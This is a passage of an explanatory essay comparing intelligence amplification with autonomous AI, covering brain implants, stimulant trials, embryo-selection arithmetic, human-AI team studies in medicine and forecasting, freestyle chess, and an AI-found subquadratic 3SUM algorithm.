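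Brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery perform far worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people who used both devices achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second with the mouse, by that experiment's measure, and less than half a bit per second with the interface. Such an interface would therefore slow down a healthy person who can use a mouse.

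Announcements sometimes give much larger figures. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the company's device, but this is a benchmark of what the hardware can carry, and nobody has communicated at that speed. Jiang separates three quantities that are often all called "bandwidth": how much neural activity an interface can record, how much of that activity a program can interpret, and how much the user can confirm they want to say. A word may be active in the language areas of the brain because the person is about to say it, or because they have just decided against it. More electrodes help with the first two and reduce errors in the third, but the user still has to choose what to say.

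High-capacity recording is still worth having. Angle compares it to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate even though the plate holds only a few characters. Jiang also expects better implants to bring large gains early on, then strongly diminishing returns as the user's own pace becomes the limit.

Getting information into the brain has proved harder than getting it out. Vinge's million-bit link would have carried information in, and the closest device built so far is the retinal implant, which uses signals from a camera to stimulate surviving cells in the eyes of blind people. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work all the recipients were still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business. A newer chip called PRIMA did better in a trial published in 2025, in which most patients with advanced macular degeneration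 regained some ability to read letters, though their restored vision was still far short of normal sight.

Writing skills or knowledge directly into the brain is even further off. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on hand size, finger strength and years of corrected mistakes. A pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would not fit another person's hands. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts could be written in, and no one has yet tried it in a way that would settle the question.

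### Stimulants

Drugs don't require surgery, and healthy people have taken them for decades to improve concentration. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of placebo-controlled experiments that tested three prescription stimulants on healthy adults. They expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and modafinil by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect.

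On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, effects of that size would equal about three points and two points. This conversion is only a rough guide, since the experiments tested memory, attention and self-control separately. With an effect of 0.21, a random person on the drug would do better than a random person on a placebo about 56 times in 100. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, at around 0.4 each, which is useful for a tired student but doesn't raise intellect to a new level.

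Gains on short tests may not carry over to harder problems either. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people each of the three drugs, and a placebo, on different days. The task was to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a knapsack's weight limit, which quickly gets difficult because there are so many possible combinations. On the drugs, participants spent longer and tried more moves than on the placebo, but their final combinations were worth slightly less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

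Stimulants also wear off within a day, so they are not the intelligence-raising drugs that RAND's science panel had expected by 2020. No approved drug meets that standard. This is roughly what one would expect from the evolutionary argument about brain improvements.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the enhancement whose effects are easiest to calculate. A couple having IVF (fertilisation in a laboratory) may have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants. The total, called a polygenic score, predicts very imperfectly how the child would do on an intelligence test. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score.

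The expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = *e*(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r*² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score can predict. It is divided by two because about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between families, and parents can choose only from the half within their own. The term *e*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* embryos is expected to be above the average one, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

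With five embryos and a score that predicts 4% of the differences, the gain is 1.16 × 15 × √0.02, or about 2.5 IQ points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached the same figure in 2019 for the technology of the time. The table shows the gains for better scores and more embryos.

| Embryos | Score predicts 4% | Score predicts 16% | Score predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.4 | 4.2 |
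| 5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Choosing from a hundred, far more than a round of IVF yields, raises the expected gain by only about 60% over choosing from ten. Better prediction helps more. The last column is close to the most it could achieve, since it assumes that a score captures nearly all the genetic influence that adds up across genes. Carl Shulman and Bostrom used the same assumption when they published similar estimates in 2014.

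Companies now advertise gains towards the middle of the table. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, was telling prospective customers to expect more than six IQ points. Actual gains are probably smaller than the formula predicts. Scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, partly because strangers also grew up in different homes. The chosen embryo may also not result in a birth. The average gain is a poor guide to the result for any one child. When Karavani and colleagues applied a score for height to families with many adult children, the child with the highest score was usually not the tallest.

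Even the largest gain in the table would leave a child within the human range. If a couple's children would average an IQ of 100, using a near-perfect genetic score to choose the best of a hundred embryos would give an expected IQ of about 119, and roughly one person in ten already scores that high. Going much further would require selecting again in each generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos for five generations would add at most 65 points, and at 25 years a generation that would take 125 years.

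They also discussed a possible shortcut. If scientists could turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could combine these into new embryos, select the best, and repeat the process in the laboratory without waiting for each generation to grow up. Researchers have already raised mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but the method is not available for people, and the last embryo in the series would still need two decades to become an adult.

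Those two decades alone made genetics very unlikely to produce superhuman people within Vinge's window. For someone to be 25 by 2030, their parents would have had to choose the embryo by about 2004. The first large study to produce a usable score for education and cognitive ability appeared in 2013, and its score predicted about 2% of the differences between people. The first child publicly reported to have been selected using polygenic scores was born in 2020, after screening for disease risks, and will turn 25 in 2045.

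### Decades against months

Differences in timing may matter more than differences in difficulty. Improving anything complicated takes repeated attempts, and each attempt on a person takes years. Asianet Newsable reports that in 2022 the FDA turned down Neuralink's application to test its implant in people, and that human trials began in 2024. The LINK trial will follow its participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). Even if every participant had the operation on the day of approval, the full results could not come before the end of 2028.

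Musk founded the company before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By the time Arbaugh had his operation in January 2024, OpenAI had released four numbered generations of GPT models. Developers now replace their best models within months and can test a new version on thousands of problems overnight.

Suppose developers release a better model every six months, and each is 10% better than the last by some measure. After 25 years and 50 rounds, their models would be about 117 times better by that measure (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117). Parents choosing embryos complete one round in the same time. The steady 10% is arbitrary, but a method with only one round would need an enormous gain in that round to keep up.

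Improvements to a model also spread much faster than improvements to a brain. After training a model, a developer can immediately run as many copies as its computers can support, all with the new abilities. Every implant requires an operation, and Neuralink took almost three years to go from one recipient to just over 30. Every selected embryo requires a pregnancy and an upbringing.

Some parts of a brain-computer interface are software and improve as quickly as other software does. Neuralink attributes its cursor record to a model that it first trained on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings, and the model kept working for weeks without recalibration. Better decoding programs probably also contributed a good deal to the fall in speech errors from 23.8% in 2023 to 5.8% in 2026. Vinge had expected advances in AI to help IA, and in brain interfaces they did, but the electrodes and the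 patient still limited how fast everything else could improve.

The record for cursor control rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in 2026, which is a doubling about every five and a half years. At that rate, a user would reach Vinge's million bits per second in around 90 years. Two results are too few to establish a trend, however, and the evidence on human behaviour suggests that speeds would level off long before then.

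### How much is due to regulation and money

Regulation, as well as biology, slowed direct enhancement. Regulators approve drugs and devices to treat medical conditions, and an ordinary memory isn't one. A company that invented a safe memory drug for healthy people would have no obvious way to get it approved, so companies have little reason to look for one. Yudkowsky exaggerated when he complained in 1999 that work on enhancing brains was illegal, but he was right that the rules discouraged it. AI developers, by contrast, could release new models without anyone's permission for most of this period. If each release had required two years of follow-up first, the public would have seen far fewer generations of AI, although laboratories could still have built them.

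The gap in funding is even wider. Neuralink's *Updates* list three investment rounds between 2021 and 2025, of $205 million, $280 million and $650 million, for a total of a little over $1.1 billion. Synchron raised $200 million in 2025. By then AI was attracting hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so Neuralink's three rounds combined were less than 1% of one year's spending on AI.

Looser rules would probably have saved years, but there is little sign that they would have brought intelligence amplification ahead of autonomous AI. The FDA rejected Neuralink's application in 2022 and approved it in May 2023, a delay of about a year. The company also had technical problems unrelated to regulation. Musk said in 2024 that only 10–15% of the electrodes in Arbaugh's implant were working, and Popular Science gives 39% for the second recipient. Even without regulation, engineers would have had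 to operate on one person, wait to see whether the electrodes held, and try again with another.

Stimulants are a useful test of whether regulation held enhancement back, because the rules have done little to stop people from trying them. Doctors can prescribe them, many students get them without a prescription, and psychologists have studied them in healthy volunteers for decades. The gains are still small. Embryo selection is legal in the United States, and clinics already sell it. Its main obstacle has been the difficulty of predicting intelligence from an embryo's genes.

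Genetic predictors of intelligence improve as researchers collect DNA and test results from more people, so a government that had paid for intelligence tests on several million volunteers in 2010 might have had today's predictors ten years sooner. Parents could then have started using them to choose embryos around 2015. But the oldest of those children would now be about eleven, and anyone who hoped to enhance people before building stronger AI would still be waiting for them to grow up.

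## When a human-machine team beats both of its members

Tool amplification doesn't require surgery or a new generation of children, so the case for intelligence amplification now rests mostly on people working with machines. The usual argument for such teams, which Licklider and Brooks both relied on, is that people and machines have different strengths, so each can cover the other's weaknesses and together they should do better than either alone.

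Besides different strengths, a team needs a way to tell which member is right. Suppose a doctor and a program each get 80 diagnoses in 100 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about 4 cases, and at least one will be right in the other 96. But in 32 of those 96 cases only one is right, and somebody has to work out which. Tossing a coin each time would bring the team back to 80.

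A team has less to gain if the doctor and the program tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on nearly 17 cases, and even a perfect judge of who was right could get only 83 right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derived a limit on this correlation from a statistical model of confidence. Above the limit, no rule that combines two answers according to each member's confidence can beat the better member. Their predictions of team accuracy closely matched the results for 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models. The limit doesn't apply to teams that talk a problem through and reach an answer neither member had at the start.

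### Better than a person, or better than both

A human-AI team that beats an unaided person may still fall short of complementarity, which means beating both the person and the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams usually assume complementarity, since otherwise they would use the better member alone.

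If people do better with a machine than without one, IA is useful, as nearly everyone in this history expected. But a forecast that human-machine teams will stay ahead of machines alone requires complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either member would alone. Otherwise, the machine would do at least as well without the person.

Most of the evidence compares teams only with people working without AI. In their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and combine published experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all comparing a team with people alone. Only 171 effects, fewer than 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other experiments could not have shown whether the person made the AI's results better or worse.

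A trial reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gain over people without AI can be. Physicians tried to diagnose five cases of rare disease. The 40 who had only an internet search got 28.0% right on average. The 36 who also had RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases, got 49.4% right and took about the same time. The trial had only these two groups, so it shows that RaDaR helped physicians, but not that physicians added anything to RaDaR. Physicians with RaDaR also reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for the others, which is a reason to worry about their ability to check its work.

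### When overriding the machine helps

In most experiments the machine makes a suggestion and the person has the last word. A simple model shows when this arrangement beats the machine alone. Let *m* be the probability that the machine is right. The person wrongly overrides it in a share *a* of the cases where it is right. Where it is wrong, the person overrides it in a share *b* of the cases, and then gives the right answer with probability *c*. The team's accuracy is

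*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*bc*

and this exceeds *m* only if

(1 − *m*)*bc* > *ma*

The left side is the share of answers the person rescues, and the right side is the share the person spoils.

Suppose the person spots half of the machine's errors (*b* = 0.5) and replaces three-quarters of those with the right answer (*c* = 0.75). If the machine is 90% accurate, it gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the person corrects 37.5 of them on average. The team beats the machine only if the person spoils fewer than 37.5 of the 900 right answers, or about 4.2%. If the machine is 99% accurate, the person corrects 3.75 of its 10 errors on average and must spoil fewer than about 0.38% of its 990 right answers. A person who spoiled no right answers would add 3.75 percentage points to the first machine's accuracy and less than 0.4 to the second's.

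Dividing both sides by *a*(1 − *m*) gives another way to see the difficulty:

*bc*/*a* > *m*/(1 − *m*)

To improve on a machine that is 75% accurate, a person must be more than 3 times as likely to correct one of its wrong answers as to spoil one of its right ones. The ratio must exceed 9 if the machine is 90% accurate, and 99 if it is 99% accurate. This calculation assumes that the person's skill stays the same as the machine improves. In practice, the person could do worse if the machine's remaining errors are on questions that people also find hard, or better if they are absurd mistakes that anyone would notice.

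Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to put real numbers into the model. They gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer and cited sources and could revise their own. CORA is a system in which a language model consults guidelines and textbooks. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one did worse.

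CORA alone would have done better still. The published counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those 644, so *a* was 10.4%. In most of the 67, they had kept their own wrong answer. They gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, so *bc* was 34%. To match CORA while correcting that share of its errors, they could have gotten wrong only 4.8% of the cases it got right, less than half the actual rate.

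The physicians did know some things CORA didn't. In 692 of the 736 cases, or 94%, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right. Someone who always knew which to trust would have beaten CORA by 6.5 points, but the physicians scored almost 5 points below CORA.

The citations seem to be part of the reason. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and since Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations deliberately, something else about the questions may have misled the physicians. The model behind CORA was also fairly weak, because the researchers wanted one that a clinic could run on its own computers. With OpenAI's GPT-5, CORA scored 93.0% on the larger set of questions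 from which they drew the sample. If physicians corrected the same share of that version's errors, they could change only about 2.5% of its right answers to wrong ones before the team stopped beating CORA alone.

### The average across experiments

To find out how often teams achieve complementarity, Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They registered their plan in advance and found 106 suitable experiments in 74 papers, with 370 measured effects. To combine the effects, they expressed each one in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

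On average, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 67 times in 100. But the teams did worse on average than the better of their two members working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The kind of task made a statistically significant difference. Teams scored 0.27 below their better member when the task was to choose among set options, and 0.19 above when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks may be due to chance, since only 34 effects came from such tasks and their confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally between a person and a machine because it mixes inspiration with routine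 filling-in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

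Two experiments illustrate this well because they used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and AIs that were both 73% accurate. In the first, people identified birds in photographs. They got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. In the second, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI. A review is either fake or genuine, so overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one (*c* = 1). Overriding still does harm when people can't tell which answers are wrong. Changing 9% of the AI's verdicts at random would lower its accuracy from 73% to 69%.

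These averages combine very different results, and most of the experiments used older AI systems that sorted or scored things. In the 2026 follow-up on generative AI, which had almost no experiments in common with the first review, Vaccaro and colleagues found nearly the same pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 after outlying experiments were removed. The agents that did the review may have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also covered only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

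### Doctors with a language model

A human-machine team can fail to beat the machine alone even when the people in it are professionals. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians using ordinary reference sources had a median score of 74% on written diagnostic cases. Physicians who also had GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial, on how to manage patients' care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, although they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

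One explanation for the first result was that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore designed a workflow for them, which they tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The physician and GPT-4 each assessed the case. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised both sets of diagnoses and invited discussion. GPT-4 gave its opinion first in one group, and the physician did in the other.

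The 70 physicians scored 85% when GPT-4 went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% when they used ordinary sources. GPT-4 alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), not significantly different from either team's score. The design closed most of the gap seen in 2024 on the same cases with the same scoring, but neither team beat GPT-4 alone.

Who went first affected the machine as well as the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 had. A machine influenced by the physician's diagnoses will share more of the physician's errors, so the team has less to gain from combining their diagnoses.

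The table compares the experiments that tested all three. In the diagnosis trials, the "person alone" had ordinary reference sources.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 |
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 |
| Diagnosis, physician first, 2026 | 75% | 87% | 82% | −5 |
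| Diagnosis, GPT-4 first, 2026 | 75% | 87% | 85% | −2 |
| Dermatology with CORA, 2026 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | −4.9 |

Reviews of the clinical evidence are cautious. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Physicians with a language model scored about five points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and management, but that figure came from just two studies. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the team did not always beat it. An abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, covering 52 studies of medical AI, also describes full complementarity as rare. Junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they considered the case and the AI's output together than when they formed their own judgment first.

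In August 2026 the health-policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went much further in the medical journal JAMA, arguing that keeping physicians in the loop to correct errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Two of the four have a financial interest in this conclusion, since one runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

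Their reasoning fits the override model, and the dermatology results support it. But the best-designed trial doesn't fully support it, since physicians working with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Nearly all the studies also used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to record. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, gave a different reason in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. Patients may well want a physician involved even if diagnoses are somewhat less accurate, but that doesn't show that physicians improve the diagnoses.

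### Forecasting, where a team can take an average

Much of the evidence on forecasting also compares people who have AI with people who don't. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which language-model assistants improved human forecasters' accuracy by 23%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which people forecast better with an assistant even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having to think again rather than from the quality of the assistant's advice.

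The benefit of working with AI can also depend on the type of question. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) tested small groups that forecast sports results with AI agents joining their discussions. The agents helped when the groups had to choose between two teams. On "over/under" questions, which ask whether a total will be above or below a set number, the groups did worse than the betting odds implied they should, with or without agents. The paper suggests this is because agents help people who already know something about the question but do little for people who are mostly guessing.

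A large field experiment in retail compared different degrees of human involvement, including none. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports that automated demand forecasts were the most accurate when uncertainty was high and the period was short, while human input improved them in stable conditions over longer periods. It also describes a bakery chain where AI made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, so greater accuracy does not always improve the results a business cares about.

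Numerical forecasts allow a form of teamwork that the override model leaves out, because nobody has to decide who is right. Suppose a shop's program is typically off by 10 units and its manager by 15, measured as root-mean-square errors, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by

½√(10² + 15²) ≈ 9.0

which is better than the program alone, even though the manager is much the worse forecaster. When one of them guesses too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 10.9 and the shop should ignore the manager.

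Averaging also stops working when the gap in skill is too wide. If the program's typical error falls to 5 while the manager's stays at 15, a simple average is typically off by 7.9. The manager's forecast can still help if the shop weights it correctly, but the best weight is only 10%, which reduces the error from 5 to about 4.7.

### Better divisions of labour

Defenders of teams can fairly object that most experiments have tested a poor kind of teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Many participants were online workers with no training in the task or using the AI. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams beat their better member by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few experiments, the true effect could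 be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain.

The 2026 follow-up gives this objection some more support. Teams that divided the work did better relative to their best member than teams that didn't, and online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because they tested many overlapping features of the experiments. Researchers who divide the labour carefully may also choose tasks that are easy to divide.

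Lack of expertise explains only part of the shortfall. The physicians who did worse than CORA were trained in the subject, and 20 of the 46 had at least ten years' experience after their residency, but they lacked a reliable way to tell when CORA was wrong. In the 2024 review, neither explanations from the AI, which designers often add for this purpose, nor information about its confidence significantly improved teams' results relative to their better member.

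The clearest success in medicine came from a design in which no one had to make that judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models gave for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only medical professionals or only AI models. People and AI models made systematically different errors, so when one missed a diagnosis, the other often supplied it.

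This is full complementarity, and it shows that people can still be useful when an AI is more accurate on average. But their role here is narrower than Licklider had in mind. They contribute independent opinions to be counted with the others, whereas he expected people to set the goals and judge the results. The most accurate groups also contained several people and several models, and few hospitals could afford to have several doctors diagnose every patient.

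Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of what a person contributes, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hospital's machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Nine of them do one unit of harm each, and the tenth, a missed emergency, does 100, for a total of 109. A reviewer who catches only the emergency, and changes 20 right answers to wrong ones that do one unit of harm each, reduces the total to 29. The team now makes 29 errors instead of 10, so it would score far below the machine alone in any of the trials above, but the hospital would be right to keep the reviewer.

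## How long a team's advantage lasts: chess, programming and mathematics

The trials with physicians compared a team and a machine at one moment. Repeating such comparisons as machines improve gives a rough measure of how long Licklider's interim lasts. The interim begins when people first get better results with a machine than without one, and it ends when the machine does as well alone as it does with a person's help. The machine usually overtakes the unaided person somewhere in between. The time from then until the interim ends shows how long people can still improve on what the machine does alone, even though it is already better than they are.

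Both dates depend on the person and the task. A grandmaster may still improve a program's play years after an amateur has started to make it worse. A mathematician who can no longer help find a proof may still decide which theorems are worth proving.

### Chess from 1993 to the end of freestyle

In 1993, Vinge proposed admitting human-computer teams to chess tournaments, hoping this would stimulate IA research just as admitting computers had stimulated AI research.

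Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated player, tried the idea in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes six games with 60 minutes per player. The players could consult a database of past games in the third and fourth, and had only chess engines in the others. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and he later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The engines probably made both men play better, but they helped Topalov, the weaker player, more.

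People could still do several things that engines of that period did badly. *The Rise and Fall*, part of an online compilation on computer chess, mentions steering the engine towards lines it would have neglected and guiding it through endgames that needed a long-term plan. A person could do both without calculating better than the engine.

"Freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any mixture of people and computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the best-known one in 2005 under the name ZackS, using ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported that three grandmasters with computers had eliminated every opponent "of the predominantly computer kind" except ZackS. Even experts following the games had apparently mistaken ZackS for an engine playing almost alone.

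*AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse process. His conclusion rests on one tournament that ended in a short knockout, where a few games decide the result, but people have repeated it ever since as a general truth about teams.

### When engines caught up

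The first sign that the teams' advantage might not last came two years later. Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine called Rybka, playing by itself on 32 processors, finished first in the qualifying round of the sixth event in the same series. Only a few experienced human competitors qualified with it. But most teams had far fewer processors, so people may still have helped their teams, just less than the extra hardware helped Rybka.

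In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to judge play from all eight events in the series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by computers alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have supplied about half of the best 100 performances. Freestyle entrants supplied 85 of the 100 that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move. But when Regan ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the freestyle entrants' share was slightly below half.

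The teams therefore found the best move more often, but on average they lost about as much through their mistakes as the engines did. Some of the engines also had more time. In the matches where they made the smallest errors, they had two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle entrants had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. This evidence suggests that people were still adding something in 2008, but only a little.

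A mixed team won again in 2014. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes an online event in which each of 30 entrants played all the others over two months. Anson Williams and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, finished a point ahead of the runner-up. The writer Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that year that mixed teams had won 53 games in the event and engines playing alone had won 42. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many entrants of each kind took part. Thirty entrants play 435 games, so if Kelly counted every decisive game, 340 games (78%) were drawn.

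Draws are an even bigger obstacle in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move. The international federation does not forbid computers, practically everyone at the top uses them, and most games at that level now end in draws. Human judgement may still count, as some people infer from the game's survival, but this is hard to test. The entrants are all people, so there is no engine playing alone to compare them with, and the draws would hide a small contribution. Suppose a player's judgement raises the chance of winning a game from 1% to 2%, while the chance of losing stays at 1%. The player's average score rises from 0.5 points a game to 0.505. It would take about 1,200 games, or 75 tournaments of 16 games each, to distinguish that reliably from luck.

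The start and end dates for chess are therefore both disputed. Engines became useful partners some time between 1993, when Vinge wrote, and 1998. People stopped improving the result in 2007 if the qualifying round is decisive, or around 2014 according to *AI in Chess*, though some correspondence players would say they still improve it. Excluding those players, the team's advantage lasted between 9 and 21 years. Licklider's guess of fifteen years for using the partnership is in the middle of that range, although it was about thinking in general.

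IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, so people remained useful for roughly 10 to 17 years after a machine first defeated the world's best player. The gap has since grown, and *AI in Chess* puts the best engine about 820 rating points above the best human. The standard rating formula gives the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(820/400)) per game, or less than one point in a hundred games.

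### Gowers's forecast for mathematics

The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a forecast much like Licklider's in his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*. He asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, and imagined a mathematician and a computer talking through a problem about evenly spaced whole numbers. The computer supplied examples, known results and standard methods, and the mathematician decided what to try next. Gowers expected this kind of collaboration to come first. He thought computers would become better than people at proving theorems before the end of the century, and that the work left for mathematicians would be learning to use them well.

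He got the order right. His date was several decades too cautious, at least for finding proofs, as two results from October 2026 show.

The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of *n* whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −8, 3 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Researchers had conjectured that no method could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount, and used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believed the conjecture. According to the notes, the main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and there was unfortunately no deeper theorem to support the belief.

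*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1%, and the method's overhead would outweigh that saving many times over. The result matters because it refutes the conjecture, along with a similar one about finding shortest routes through a network.

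Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying a table with *N* rows and *D* columns by one with *D* rows and *N* columns gives a product with *N*² entries, but only about *N*²/√*D* of them are needed. Computing those one at a time takes *D* steps each, or about *N*²√*D* in total. Fast methods for the whole product take at least *N*² steps because they write down every entry. The new algorithm runs a fast method from 1982 but skips the operations that affect only entries that aren't needed, which reduces the total to about *N*²/*D*⁰·⁰⁶³ steps.

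Claude found this algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. In a session with no human input, the model produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and developed an algorithm that undermined that assumption.

Anthropic showed the result to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They replaced parts the model had needlessly invented with results already in the literature, removed the random choices from an algorithm, and supplied missing citations. They also extended the result to answer questions that arrive one at a time, and worked out further consequences. Claude helped them write the paper and check details. An internal model then verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer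 can check every step of a proof. By the test of who did the steps, autonomous AI found the proof, since people contributed only mathematics they had already published. A human-machine team wrote the paper, and the people on it made the result stronger and much easier to understand.

### What a human hint was worth

People had come close to the same discovery. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams and her student Shyan Akmal had also written up some failed attempts in notes untouched since March 2023.

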